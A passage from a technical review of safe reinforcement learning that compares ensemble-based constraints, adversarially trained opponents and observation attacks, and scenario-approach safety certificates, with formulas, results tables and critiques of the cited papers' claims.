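The guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Ensemble members are not random functions drawn from a known distribution, so no formula gives the chance that one of them is close to the truth. They can also share errors, so adding more members does not ensure that one will be close. Vignola and colleagues describe this version of SBSRL as an empirical heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

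### Pendulum and cart-pole

The first experiments used Gaussian processes on the two swing-up tasks from the ActSafe paper, with limits on the pendulum's angular speed and the cart's distance from the centre. Over five training runs per task, SBSRL stayed within the limits in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Constraining only the mean model led to violations on both tasks.

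SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. The required amount of information, $d_\sigma$, was a tuned setting. If $d_\sigma$ is too high, no policy can meet the constraint, so the algorithm switches it off early and the agent behaves as if it had no such constraint.

Besides using few models, these runs departed from the theorem in other ways. The planner discouraged violations with a fixed penalty instead of ruling them out, and Vignola and colleagues did not use the formula for the tightening. The main experiments also sampled a new random error at every step, as ActSafe does, although the theory requires sampling complete functions. Vignola and colleagues chose step-by-step sampling because it is fast and allows a direct comparison with ActSafe.

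A separate test compared it with two methods that sample complete functions. One samples them from the prior before any data is collected, and the other samples them from the updated posterior in each episode. Each used 30 models and five training runs. The violation is the largest overrun across the five evaluation episodes that follow each training episode, averaged over runs.

| Sampling method | Pendulum: reward | violation | Cart-pole: reward | violation |
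|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior | −190.3 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Functions from the posterior | −195.6 | 0 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| New error at every step | −185.5 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |

The mean and standard deviation of the one nonzero entry match a single violation in five runs. The version closest to the theorem was as safe as the fast one and earned almost the same reward. Independent errors therefore did no visible harm on these tasks, perhaps because the models were already accurate after a few episodes.

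### A race car at 60 Hz

Vignola and colleagues then tested the neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times per second, and delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made the latest measurement out of date. The agent therefore also received earlier measurements and actions, which increased its input to 45 numbers. Gaussian processes work poorly with inputs of that size and large datasets.

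Cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard crashes. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes at 60 Hz, to train the five models and the critics. The agent then learned on the track for 75 episodes.

The cost critic receives a model's index along with the state and action, so it can estimate the cost under each of the five models separately. SBSRL applies the cost limit to each estimate. In three training runs, the mean cost stayed within budget throughout, and the reward rose above that of the initial policy. A version that limited only the average of the five estimates had higher costs during training.

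This is the most convincing of the experiments because it used real hardware, but it had only three runs, and the initial dataset came from a policy that was already safe. The comparison isolates the effect of enforcing the limit on every model, but does not measure how much of the safety came from the seven minutes of prior data.

### Simulated benchmarks

An appendix covers five simulated tasks: a robot driving to a goal, a race car, a humanoid, a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. For each task, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting points on a fixed dataset and ran online learning five times from each, for 25 runs. The policy that collected the data was allowed to be unsafe, so "safe throughout learning" applies only to the online phase.

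They compared SBSRL with two other algorithms. MBPO has the same basic design but no protection against model error, and it exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. The second algorithm, SOOPER, comes from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). It explores optimistically and falls back on a cautious policy when its pessimistic estimates show a risk of exceeding the limit. Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER is safe throughout learning and tested it on real hardware.

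SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on all five tasks and earned more reward than the safe baselines. A version that limited only the mean of the critics' estimates earned similar rewards but did not consistently meet the limit. The plots show the middle 95% of runs, which is more informative about unlucky runs than a standard error. But the 25 runs share five starting points and one dataset per task, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent runs would.

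On the cart-pole task, Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of models. Five were enough to keep the agent safe in that test. With larger ensembles, the agent stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward.

### The limit is still an average

Every constraint in SBSRL limits expected cost. With a budget of 25 and a tightening of up to 15, the 90/10 policy from the first section would satisfy all of these constraints even if all $M$ models were exactly right.

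It is odd to limit an average during learning, because the agent runs each policy for only one episode before changing it. The operator gets a limit on the expected total cost instead. With a budget of 15 per episode, the expected total over 75 episodes is at most 1,125, but a single crash could account for most of that.

The tests are also weak at detecting such crashes. In the comparison of sampling methods, each check used five evaluation episodes, and the 90/10 policy would have a 59% chance of showing no cost in any of them.

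As a stricter alternative, Prajapat and colleagues limit every state the system visits. They guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never leaves the permitted region. This guarantee requires bounded noise and a controller that replans at every step. With 70 models, one planning step for the pendulum took about 105 milliseconds on a modern graphics card, while the simulation needed a new action every 15 milliseconds. A trained policy avoids that delay, and Vignola and colleagues name limits on individual states as a direction for future work.

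## Can a trained adversary find the dangerous scenarios?

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary training, so an agent may never learn to handle them. Adversarial training adds a second learner, the adversary, whose task is to create them. In this section, "worst case" therefore means the worst behaviour by an adversary. This adversary acts during the episode and can respond to the agent's actions, whereas the adversary in CVaR's dual form can only change the probabilities of outcomes.

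The usual model is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $\bar a_t$, and both affect the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \bar a_t) + \omega_t ,$$

where $\omega_t$ is random noise. With $\nu$ for the adversary's policy, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; J_R(\pi,\nu) .$$

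In practice, both policies are neural networks that train in turns. The agent improves against the current adversary, then the adversary trains to exploit weaknesses in the improved agent. The two can cycle through the same strategies. If the agent learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary may switch to pushing from the right, and the agent may then forget how to handle pushes from the left.

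### A risk-seeking opponent

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from 2017, trains an adversary to lower the agent's average reward. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such an adversary does not actively look for catastrophes. They trained a cautious driver and a risk-seeking adversary that took turns controlling one car on a simulated race track. The driver controlled the car for ten steps, then the adversary controlled it for one.

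Each player had an ensemble of ten value estimates. The driver scored an action by its average value minus 0.1 times the variance between the estimates, and the adversary scored an action by its average value plus 0.1 times the variance between its own estimates. The driver therefore avoided actions on which its estimates differed, while the adversary sought out actions on which its own differed. Progress along the track earned a small reward, and every step in which the car was stuck or damaged brought a penalty of 2.5.

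The table shows the best average crash penalty per episode for each training method, under three test conditions.

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value estimate, no disturbances | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, no disturbances | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random actions, variance term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
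| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, variance term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to one crash step in 25 episodes, and a penalty of 2.0 corresponds to twenty such steps. Only the combination of an adversary and the variance term protected the driver against a trained opponent.

Random actions are a poor substitute for a trained adversary because the car hits the wall only after several steering errors in the same direction. If a third of the available actions steer towards the wall, five random actions in a row will all do so with probability 1/243, whereas an adversary can choose such actions every time.

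The variance that Pan and colleagues call "risk" mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, as disagreement does in other ensembles. Their method uses a hand-picked crash penalty and variance weight instead of a cost budget.

### RHC-UCRL: an adversary and an unknown environment

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) added a safety constraint to the game. Its example is a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. If the car pushes in, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up and close the gap. A fixed set of plausible models does not capture this well, because the other drivers' behaviour depends on the car's policy.

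The constraint uses a safety score, which should be high, in place of a cost. With $J_U$ for the expected total score in an episode and $b$ for the required minimum, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J_R(\pi,\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\nu J_U(\pi,\nu) \ge b .$$

The requirement must hold against every adversary, but it is still an average over the random noise.

The agent also has to learn the dynamics $f$. Its data give a prediction $\mu$ and a confidence band of $\beta\sigma$ on either side. The algorithm, RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning), picks a model inside the band with a function $\eta$ whose values lie between −1 and 1:

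$$\tilde f(s,a,\bar a) = \mu(s,a,\bar a) + \beta\,\eta(s,a,\bar a)\,\sigma(s,a,\bar a) .$$

Suppose the model predicts a gap of 10 metres to the next car, and $\beta\sigma$ is 2 metres. Then $\eta = 1$ gives a gap of 12 metres and $\eta = -1$ gives 8. "Hallucination" refers to planning with transitions like these, which are plausible but unobserved by the agent. The algorithm can train $\eta$ like a policy, as if it were an extra set of controls, instead of searching through a list of models. The optimistic estimate of a policy's reward or safety score uses the $\eta$ that maximises it, and the pessimistic estimate uses the $\eta$ that minimises it.

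An ordinary multiplier fails here because, as in robust constrained problems, reward and safety can have different worst cases. RHC-UCRL instead uses a penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the constraint:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \bigl\{ J_R(\pi,\nu) - \lambda\,\bigl[b - J_U(\pi,\nu)\bigr]^+ \bigr\} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is fixed at a high value. Suppose $b = 10$ and $\lambda = 30$. A safety score of 9 lowers the objective by 30 under either method. A score of 12 would raise it by 60 with an ordinary multiplier, but the new penalty gives no credit for extra safety. If a policy meets the requirement against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and the adversary can attack only the reward.

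A policy that falls short of the safety requirement by $v$ against some adversary loses $\lambda v$. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and a safe policy exists, the best policy can therefore fall short by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$.

In each episode, RHC-UCRL takes three steps:

1. Choose the agent's policy that does best against its worst adversary under the optimistic estimates.
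2. Choose the adversary that does the most damage to this policy under the pessimistic estimates.
3. Run both for one episode and update the model with the new data.

Because the first step is optimistic about safety too, the agent may run a policy that is safe only under the most favourable plausible model. Unlike SBSRL, RHC-UCRL therefore does not guarantee safety during learning. It also has to control the adversary in the third step, which is easy in a simulator but impossible when the adversary represents other drivers on a real road.

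### Regret and violation bounds

The theory measures two totals over $T$ episodes:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \Bigl[ \min_\nu J_R(\pi^*,\nu) - \min_\nu J_R(\pi_t,\nu) \Bigr], \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl[ b - J_U(\pi_t,\nu_t) \bigr]^+ .$$

The regret $R_T$ is the worst-case reward that the agent loses by not using the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the start. The violation $V_T$ adds up the shortfalls in safety, and a very safe episode cannot cancel an unsafe one. With high probability, and leaving out constant factors,

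$$R_T \lesssim (L_r + \lambda L_u)\,(\beta_T C)^H H^{3/2} \sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}, \qquad V_T \lesssim L_u (1+\xi)\,(\beta_T C)^H H^{3/2} \sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T} .$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $L_r$ and $L_u$ measure how steeply the reward and safety score can change, $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and $\xi$ accounts for violations that the finite penalty does not prevent. If the dynamics are easy enough to learn, both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the per-episode averages go to zero.

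The factor $(\beta_T C)^H$ grows exponentially with episode length because every step can amplify errors from earlier steps. The constant $C$ is always above 1, and it is at least 2 if a difference between two states can persist undiminished to the next step. Suppose $C = 2$, $\beta_T$ stays at 2 and all factors other than $H$ and $T$ equal 1. For episodes of 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the bound on average regret falls below the highest possible total reward only after about 11 trillion episodes. RH-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm on which RHC-UCRL builds, has the same exponential dependence.

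The size of the penalty also affects the growth rates, which can exceed $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem sets $\lambda = T^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2, so the regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$. The penalty does not deter violations of up to a constant times $R_{\max}/\lambda$ per episode, and these can add up to order $T^{1-\kappa}$. A higher penalty improves the violation rate but worsens the regret rate. At $\kappa = 1/4$, both are $T^{3/4}$.

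Regret compares policies under their worst adversaries, but $V_T$ counts only violations against the adversary $\nu_t$ that the algorithm ran. In theory, this makes little difference if the adversary minimises the objective perfectly and the penalty is high. Such an adversary will choose a severe violation whenever one is available, so it comes within $R_{\max}/\lambda$ of the worst violation, apart from errors in the model. In the experiments, however, the adversary was a neural network trained by gradient steps, which may not minimise the objective perfectly.

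### CartPole and Pendulum

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two small simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while the adversary disturbs the cart's velocity and the pole's rotation. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, summed over the episode, with a limit of 30. With $\lambda = 30$, RHC-UCRL's reward approached the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less reward, and its cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000 onward.

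In Pendulum, each step with the pendulum's height below 0.7 has a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 50$, RHC-UCRL's reward settled after about 1,000 episodes and its cost stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation.

These comparisons show that the penalty works, but not whether the adversary helps, because both algorithms trained with an adversary and only RHC-UCRL had a safety constraint. A constrained agent trained without an adversary might have done just as well. Ganguly and colleagues left out existing robust constrained methods, arguing that these address a different kind of uncertainty.

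### Earlier safety games

Bossens's Adversarial RCPG trained an adversarial model under a cost constraint in 2023, and three other works from that year set up safety games with an opponent that chooses actions. Ganguly and colleagues therefore make too broad a claim when they describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with explicit adversarial dynamics.

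*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) extended its framework to a game in which an adversary tries to push the agent into unsafe states. The agent may take only actions that keep it out of those states whatever the adversary does. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023), Li, Hu and colleagues reported no violations against learned disturbances on classic control tasks.

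The closest predecessor is DRAC (dually robust actor-critic), from Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*. It trains two adversaries, one to break the safety constraint and one to lower the reward, so it does not need one opponent to play both parts. The constraint applies to every state the agent visits. If $h(s) \ge 0$ means that a state is safe, the safety value of a policy is the lowest $h$ that the safety adversary can force:

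$$\min_\nu \min_t \; h(s_t) .$$

An agent that is currently safe may already be unable to avoid a future violation. For example, if a car needs 25 metres to stop and is 20 metres from a wall, no action can prevent a crash. DRAC therefore learns the robust invariant set, which contains the states from which some policy can stay safe forever against any disturbance. While the agent is in this set, it maximises reward using only actions that keep it there. If it is outside the set, it ignores reward and tries to limit the violation.

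Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of DRAC converges to the best policy when states and actions are finite and the dynamics have no randomness. In tests on a cart-pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, only DRAC and a variant without the reward adversary stayed safe under every condition. SAC with a multiplier was safe without disturbances but not under attack. However, the attacks came from DRAC's own two adversaries, which it had trained against.

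RHC-UCRL's narrower claim is more plausible, because none of these works both limits the *expected total* cost of an episode and bounds regret and constraint violation while learning unknown continuous dynamics.

### TCRL: attacks on what the agent observes

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary that can falsify the agent's observations but cannot change the environment, so it can cause harm only through the actions the agent takes on false information. At step $t$, the agent receives $s_t + p_t$ instead of the true state $s_t$, where the perturbation $p_t$ can be no larger than $\varepsilon$.

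TCRL stands for temporal-coupled robust constrained reinforcement learning. "Temporal-coupled" means that each perturbation depends on the one before:

$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \le \bar\varepsilon_t, \qquad \bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \rho\,\lVert p_{t-1} \rVert ,$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Early in an episode the false signal can change only a little from step to step, and the permitted change grows over time. Xu and colleagues give two examples. An attacker shines a laser at a car's camera and slowly raises its intensity, until the car mistakes the glare for lane markings and steers into oncoming traffic. Another feeds a warehouse robot false positions that drift steadily sideways until it enters an area with hazardous materials.

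Independent random perturbations can miss such failures because they mostly cancel out, like the independent model errors in ActSafe's simulations. Suppose an attacker can shift a robot's reported position by up to 10 cm, and a shelf stands 8 cm to the side of its path. If the error grows to 10 cm and stays there, the robot corrects for it and hits the shelf. A slow drift is also less likely to set off an alarm than a sudden jump.

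The coupling rule restricts the attacker. An attacker without the rule can also use every coupled sequence within $\varepsilon$, so a perfectly planned attack without the rule does at least as much damage as any coupled one. The case for coupling is that it makes attacks more realistic and perhaps easier to find.

TCRL does not train an attacker at all. Its cost critic assumes that the agent will be misled as badly as possible at every future step:

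$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \Bigl[ \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c(s',a') \Bigr] ,$$

where $\Omega(s')$ contains every action that the policy could choose for some observation within $\varepsilon$ of $s'$. Bounds on the policy network's output give a range that includes all these actions. If small errors in position could make the robot steer anywhere between 10 degrees left and 30 degrees right, the critic uses the most costly angle in that range. The multiplier method then keeps this worst-case cost within budget. As printed, the training formula takes a minimum where the definition has a maximum. That would estimate the *lowest* cost, so it is presumably a misprint.

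Because the set $\Omega$ does not depend on the previous perturbation, the critic in principle protects against every sequence of perturbations within $\varepsilon$, whether or not they are coupled.

TCRL also has two constraints on the agent's rewards. One keeps successive rewards from being strongly correlated, and the other stops their distribution from changing abruptly. Xu and colleagues argue that these constraints make it harder for an attacker to learn the reward function from past rewards.

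### Results under attack

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL with a ball and a car on two tasks, driving in a circle and running between boundaries. The table shows the average cost over 10 training runs and 50 test episodes. The max-cost attack uses the perturbation that maximises the cost critic's estimate at each step and has no coupling rule. The coupled attack is designed to lower reward and raise cost. All three agents use PPO with a multiplier, and one trained against the max-cost attack.

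| Task | No robust training: coupled | Max-cost training: coupled | Max-cost training: max-cost | TCRL: coupled | TCRL: max-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 8.58 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 4.58 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.74 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack on every task. The claimed reduction of up to 190 times comes from the car's running task, where an agent trained with random noise had a cost of 34.52 and TCRL had 0.18. The agent with max-cost training had 0.36, only twice TCRL's cost.

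The max-cost attack did three to four times as much damage to TCRL on every task as the coupled attack, which was supposed to be the worst case. The agent trained against the max-cost attack resisted it better than TCRL did.

On all four tasks, TCRL earned more reward under the coupled attack than without any attack, which is another reason to doubt the attack. On the car's running task, the reward rose from 760 to 900 and the cost from 0 to 0.18. The attacker's objective was to minimise reward minus a fraction of cost, so it would have done better to leave the observations unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy, but an attack that raises its target's reward is a weak test of safety.

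Without the worst-case cost critic, the cost under the coupled attack rose on every task, for example from 1.56 to 27.60 for the running ball. Removing the two reward constraints lowered the reward on every task but cut the cost to zero on two of them.

### How strong should the adversary be?

Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway with 15 cm to spare on each side. If the adversary can shove it 20 cm sideways at any moment, no policy can get through safely, and the robot will learn to stay away from doors. If the adversary can shove it only 1 cm, almost any policy will get through, and adversarial training adds little. The useful range is in between, and it depends on which disturbances the robot will meet in use.

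A strong adversary can also ruin training before the agent has learned anything. Pan and colleagues found that their driver could not earn any reward if the adversary was present from the start, so they added it only after 550,000 steps and let it act on only one step in eleven. DRAC's adversary can push the cart only half as hard as the agent can, and can alter the racing car's controls by only a quarter of their range. RHC-UCRL's adversary has a fixed range of disturbances, and the attackers in the TCRL experiments must keep each perturbation within $\varepsilon$.

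Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, vary the adversary's strength by state. They observed that a simulated walker trained against an unrestricted adversary spent much of its time fallen or nearly fallen, where it learned little. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary when the walker is already unstable, for instance when its torso is too low, which reduces the incentive to attack a walker that is about to fall. This makes training easier but gives the walker less practice at recovering from the states in which accidents happen.

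Another approach limits how far the adversary can change the probabilities of events. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Raising the chance of a strong gust from 1% to 10% uses a KL budget of about 0.14. The designer can relate such a budget to known frequencies, but this adversary, like CVaR's, cannot create events that the model rules out. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses a KL limit to keep its adversary's traffic close to a reference model. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) bases its game on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

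Kim and Sreenath tested their method, RAPO, on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. The load was at least twice as heavy and the cable at least twice as long as in training, and the random forces were up to twice as strong. The drone crashed in 40% of test flights after ordinary PPO training, 25% after RARL, 12% after training with randomly varied physics and never after RAPO. On this task, RARL's trained adversary protected the drone less well than random variation did. RAPO's result comes from 20 flights, so, as with 20 clean crossings of the wet ramp, the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%.

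Even a well-chosen limit on strength does not ensure that the adversary finds the worst attack within it. For any trained adversary $\hat\nu$,

$$J_C(\pi,\hat\nu) \;\le\; \max_\nu J_C(\pi,\nu) .$$

If the adversary pushes the expected cost over budget, the policy violates the constraint. If it doesn't, the policy may be safe, or the adversary may have missed the scenarios that exceed the budget. Training an adversary therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

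A new adversary trained against the finished agent, which can no longer adapt, is a better test than the opponent from training. Wu and colleagues ran this test and measured reward. On the walking task, RACER averaged 300 and RARL 258, with standard deviations of about 50 across five runs, so the difference is uncertain. RHC-UCRL's published tests do not include a newly trained adversary.

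## Can generated scenarios tighten a safety guarantee?

Random testing can put an upper limit on risk, which a trained adversary cannot do. If a policy completes many independently sampled episodes and few go wrong, testers can calculate a statistical upper limit on how often it will go wrong in future. "Worst case" here means the worst outcomes in one environment, and the guarantee limits their probability.

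In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a neural network to generate dangerous situations that rarely occur in random episodes, and train the agent on them. They report a much narrower range for the probability of unsafe behaviour.

### Counting unsafe episodes

Suppose a fixed policy runs for $N$ episodes and $k$ of them are unsafe. An episode might count as unsafe if its cost exceeds the budget, for example. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, compute an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the true probability of an unsafe episode by solving

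$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \delta .$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer unsafe episodes if the true probability is $\varepsilon$. Any higher probability would make that chance smaller than $\delta$, so the limit $\varepsilon$ holds with confidence $1-\delta$. The limit is 13.9% for $N = 20$, $k = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, as in the wet-ramp example, and 7.5% for $N = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

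Such a test would detect the 90/10 policy's overruns. About 100 of its 1,000 test episodes would go over budget, giving an upper limit of about 13% on the probability of an overrun. Like a value-at-risk constraint, though, the test does not measure the size of the overrun.

### The scenario approach

The formula above requires the designer to choose the policy before the test. The scenario approach, a theory from control engineering, applies when the designer uses the samples to make the choice. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2008) describes the basic version. A designer who wants a solution that works under infinitely many conditions draws $N$ of them at random and finds the best solution that satisfies those $N$. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that this solution fails under a new condition.

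*A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) extends this to solutions that ignore some of the samples. In its example, the task is to fit the narrowest strip that contains 2,000 data points scattered around a curve. A strip around all the points is 6.08 wide, and it is nearly certain that at most 1.7% of future points will fall outside it. Discarding 90 outlying points cuts the width to 2.06 but raises the limit to 9.7%.

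Suppose the solution has $m$ adjustable numbers (five for the strip), and $k$ samples are discarded. The theorem guarantees a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta .$$

For the guarantee to hold, the samples must be independent draws from the distribution that the solution will face. Each sample's constraint must be convex, which means that if two solutions satisfy it, so does every mixture of the two. The final solution must also violate the constraint of every discarded sample.

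The sum resembles the one for a fixed policy, but with $k+m-1$ in place of $k$, because a solution with more adjustable numbers can fit the samples more closely without working better on new ones. The factor in front accounts for choosing which samples to discard after seeing them. In the proof, Campi and Garatti first fix a group of $k$ samples and solve the problem without them. If the solution's true violation probability is $v$, it violates the constraints from all $k$ samples with probability $v^k$, since the samples are independent. Averaging this probability over values of $v$ above $\varepsilon$, then summing over all the groups that an algorithm could discard, gives the left side of the inequality.

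Raising the confidence level requires relatively few additional samples. With three adjustable numbers, no discarded samples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the inequality requires 220 samples for $\delta = 0.001$ and 570 for $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

Later work adapts the theorem to particular problems. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) samples whole environments instead of episodes. The "wait-and-judge" variant replaces the number of parameters with a complexity measure computed from the samples. However, *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the computation typically grows exponentially with $N$ and that the limit remains conservative.

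### Certificates for compressed images

Prashant and Easwaran use the scenario approach to fit barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function $B(s)$ that defines a boundary between all starting states and all unsafe states. If the system can never cross the boundary, it is safe. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this to a certificate that covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starting states, with a stated confidence.

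The agent in Prashant and Easwaran's experiments sees images, which contain too many pixels for a simple certificate. They therefore compress each image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image $s$ into a Gaussian distribution $Q(z \mid s)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code. The decoder tries to reconstruct the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

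$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z \mid s)}\bigl[-\log P(s \mid z)\bigr] + 0.6\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr) ,$$

where $P(s \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution, so that similar images tend to have nearby codes and a code between two known ones usually decodes to a plausible image.

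Each certificate is a linear function of the code, $B(z) = w \cdot z + b$, and the region with $B(z) \ge 0$ counts as safe. Prashant and Easwaran fit two of them to the same $N$ episodes. The strict certificate allows a violation probability of $\varepsilon_1$, and its region grows outward from the starting states. The lenient certificate allows a higher probability, $\varepsilon_2$, and its region starts by covering almost everything and then shrinks. States inside the lenient region but outside the strict one are "tentatively unsafe".

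A linear certificate has only one flat boundary, which may be too simple for CartPole, one of the two test tasks. The cart must keep a pole upright, and the pole can fall to the left or right. If one number in the code represents the pole's angle, the safe states lie in the middle and the unsafe ones at both ends, so no single threshold on the angle separates them. The encoder could learn a number that does allow a single threshold, such as the pole's distance from upright, but its training rewards only faithful images and codes close to a Gaussian.

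### Training from tentatively unsafe starts

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent learns with ordinary PPO for 100,000 episodes, and the VAE learns from the images that the agent encounters. Prashant and Easwaran then fit the certificates and continue training for another 100,000 episodes. Their second phase works as follows:

1. Encode the recorded episodes and select the tentatively unsafe states.
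2. Pick further codes close to each selected one and decode them into new states.
3. Find the recorded episodes that passed through such states, and collect their starting states.
4. Continue training from these starts, choosing among them at random.

The more direct alternative is to place the agent in a generated state. This requires a simulator that can start from any state and an expert to set it up. A single image may also not be enough to define a state. For example, a picture of a leaning pole does not show whether the pole is falling or swinging back, so the simulator would need several frames or a separate estimate of velocity.

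The four-step version avoids these difficulties, but the generator plays only a small role in it, since every new training episode begins in a starting state that already occurred in the data. The third step also needs some measure of similarity, which the algorithm does not specify, because a generated image will almost never match a recorded one exactly. It would be useful to compare this version with one that skips the decoder and restarts from the beginnings of episodes that contained tentatively unsafe states, but Prashant and Easwaran did not report that comparison. They say they tested both versions of the second phase, but their results table has only one row per task for their method.

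### Results on Ant and CartPole

They tested the method on CartPole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The other methods in the table continued from the same first phase. Perturbed exploration adds random noise to the transitions, CoDE generates training environments, Genetic Curriculum evolves scenarios in which the agent fails, and curriculum adversarial training exposes the agent to increasingly strong disturbances. The ranges run from $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_2$, and rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. All values are averages over several training runs.

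| Training | Ant: range | Ant: reward | CartPole: range | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.80 |
| Prashant and Easwaran's second phase | 0.09–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO with extra random actions | 0.22–0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19–0.52 | 0.83 |
| Perturbed exploration | 0.12–0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12–0.51 | 0.62 |
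| CoDE | 0.08–0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.97 |
| Genetic Curriculum | 0.14–0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06–0.24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.95 |

The new method has the narrowest range and the lowest upper value on both tasks, with rewards close to the best. More PPO training raised the reward on Ant but also raised both ends of the range, so longer training alone does not explain the new method's improvement. Random noise did no better. The methods that deliberately choose their training scenarios all had a lower upper value than more PPO training, except Genetic Curriculum on Ant, which matched it.

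Curriculum adversarial training came close, with upper values of 0.24 and 0.19 compared with 0.18 and 0.15. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so the gap on CartPole in particular could be due to chance. Perturbed exploration has the same range on both tasks, which may be a copying error. Even the lowest upper value, 0.15, would allow about one unsafe episode in seven.

### Does the guarantee follow from the theorem?

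Prashant and Easwaran did not solve Campi and Garatti's inequality to obtain these values. They used a simpler formula, which they present as a corollary:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+m-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Bigr) .$$

This corollary's guarantee is stronger than its theorem supports. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 episodes are unsafe and that the certificate has 11 parameters, as it would with a code of ten numbers.

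| Calculation | Upper limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, simple count | 7.5% |
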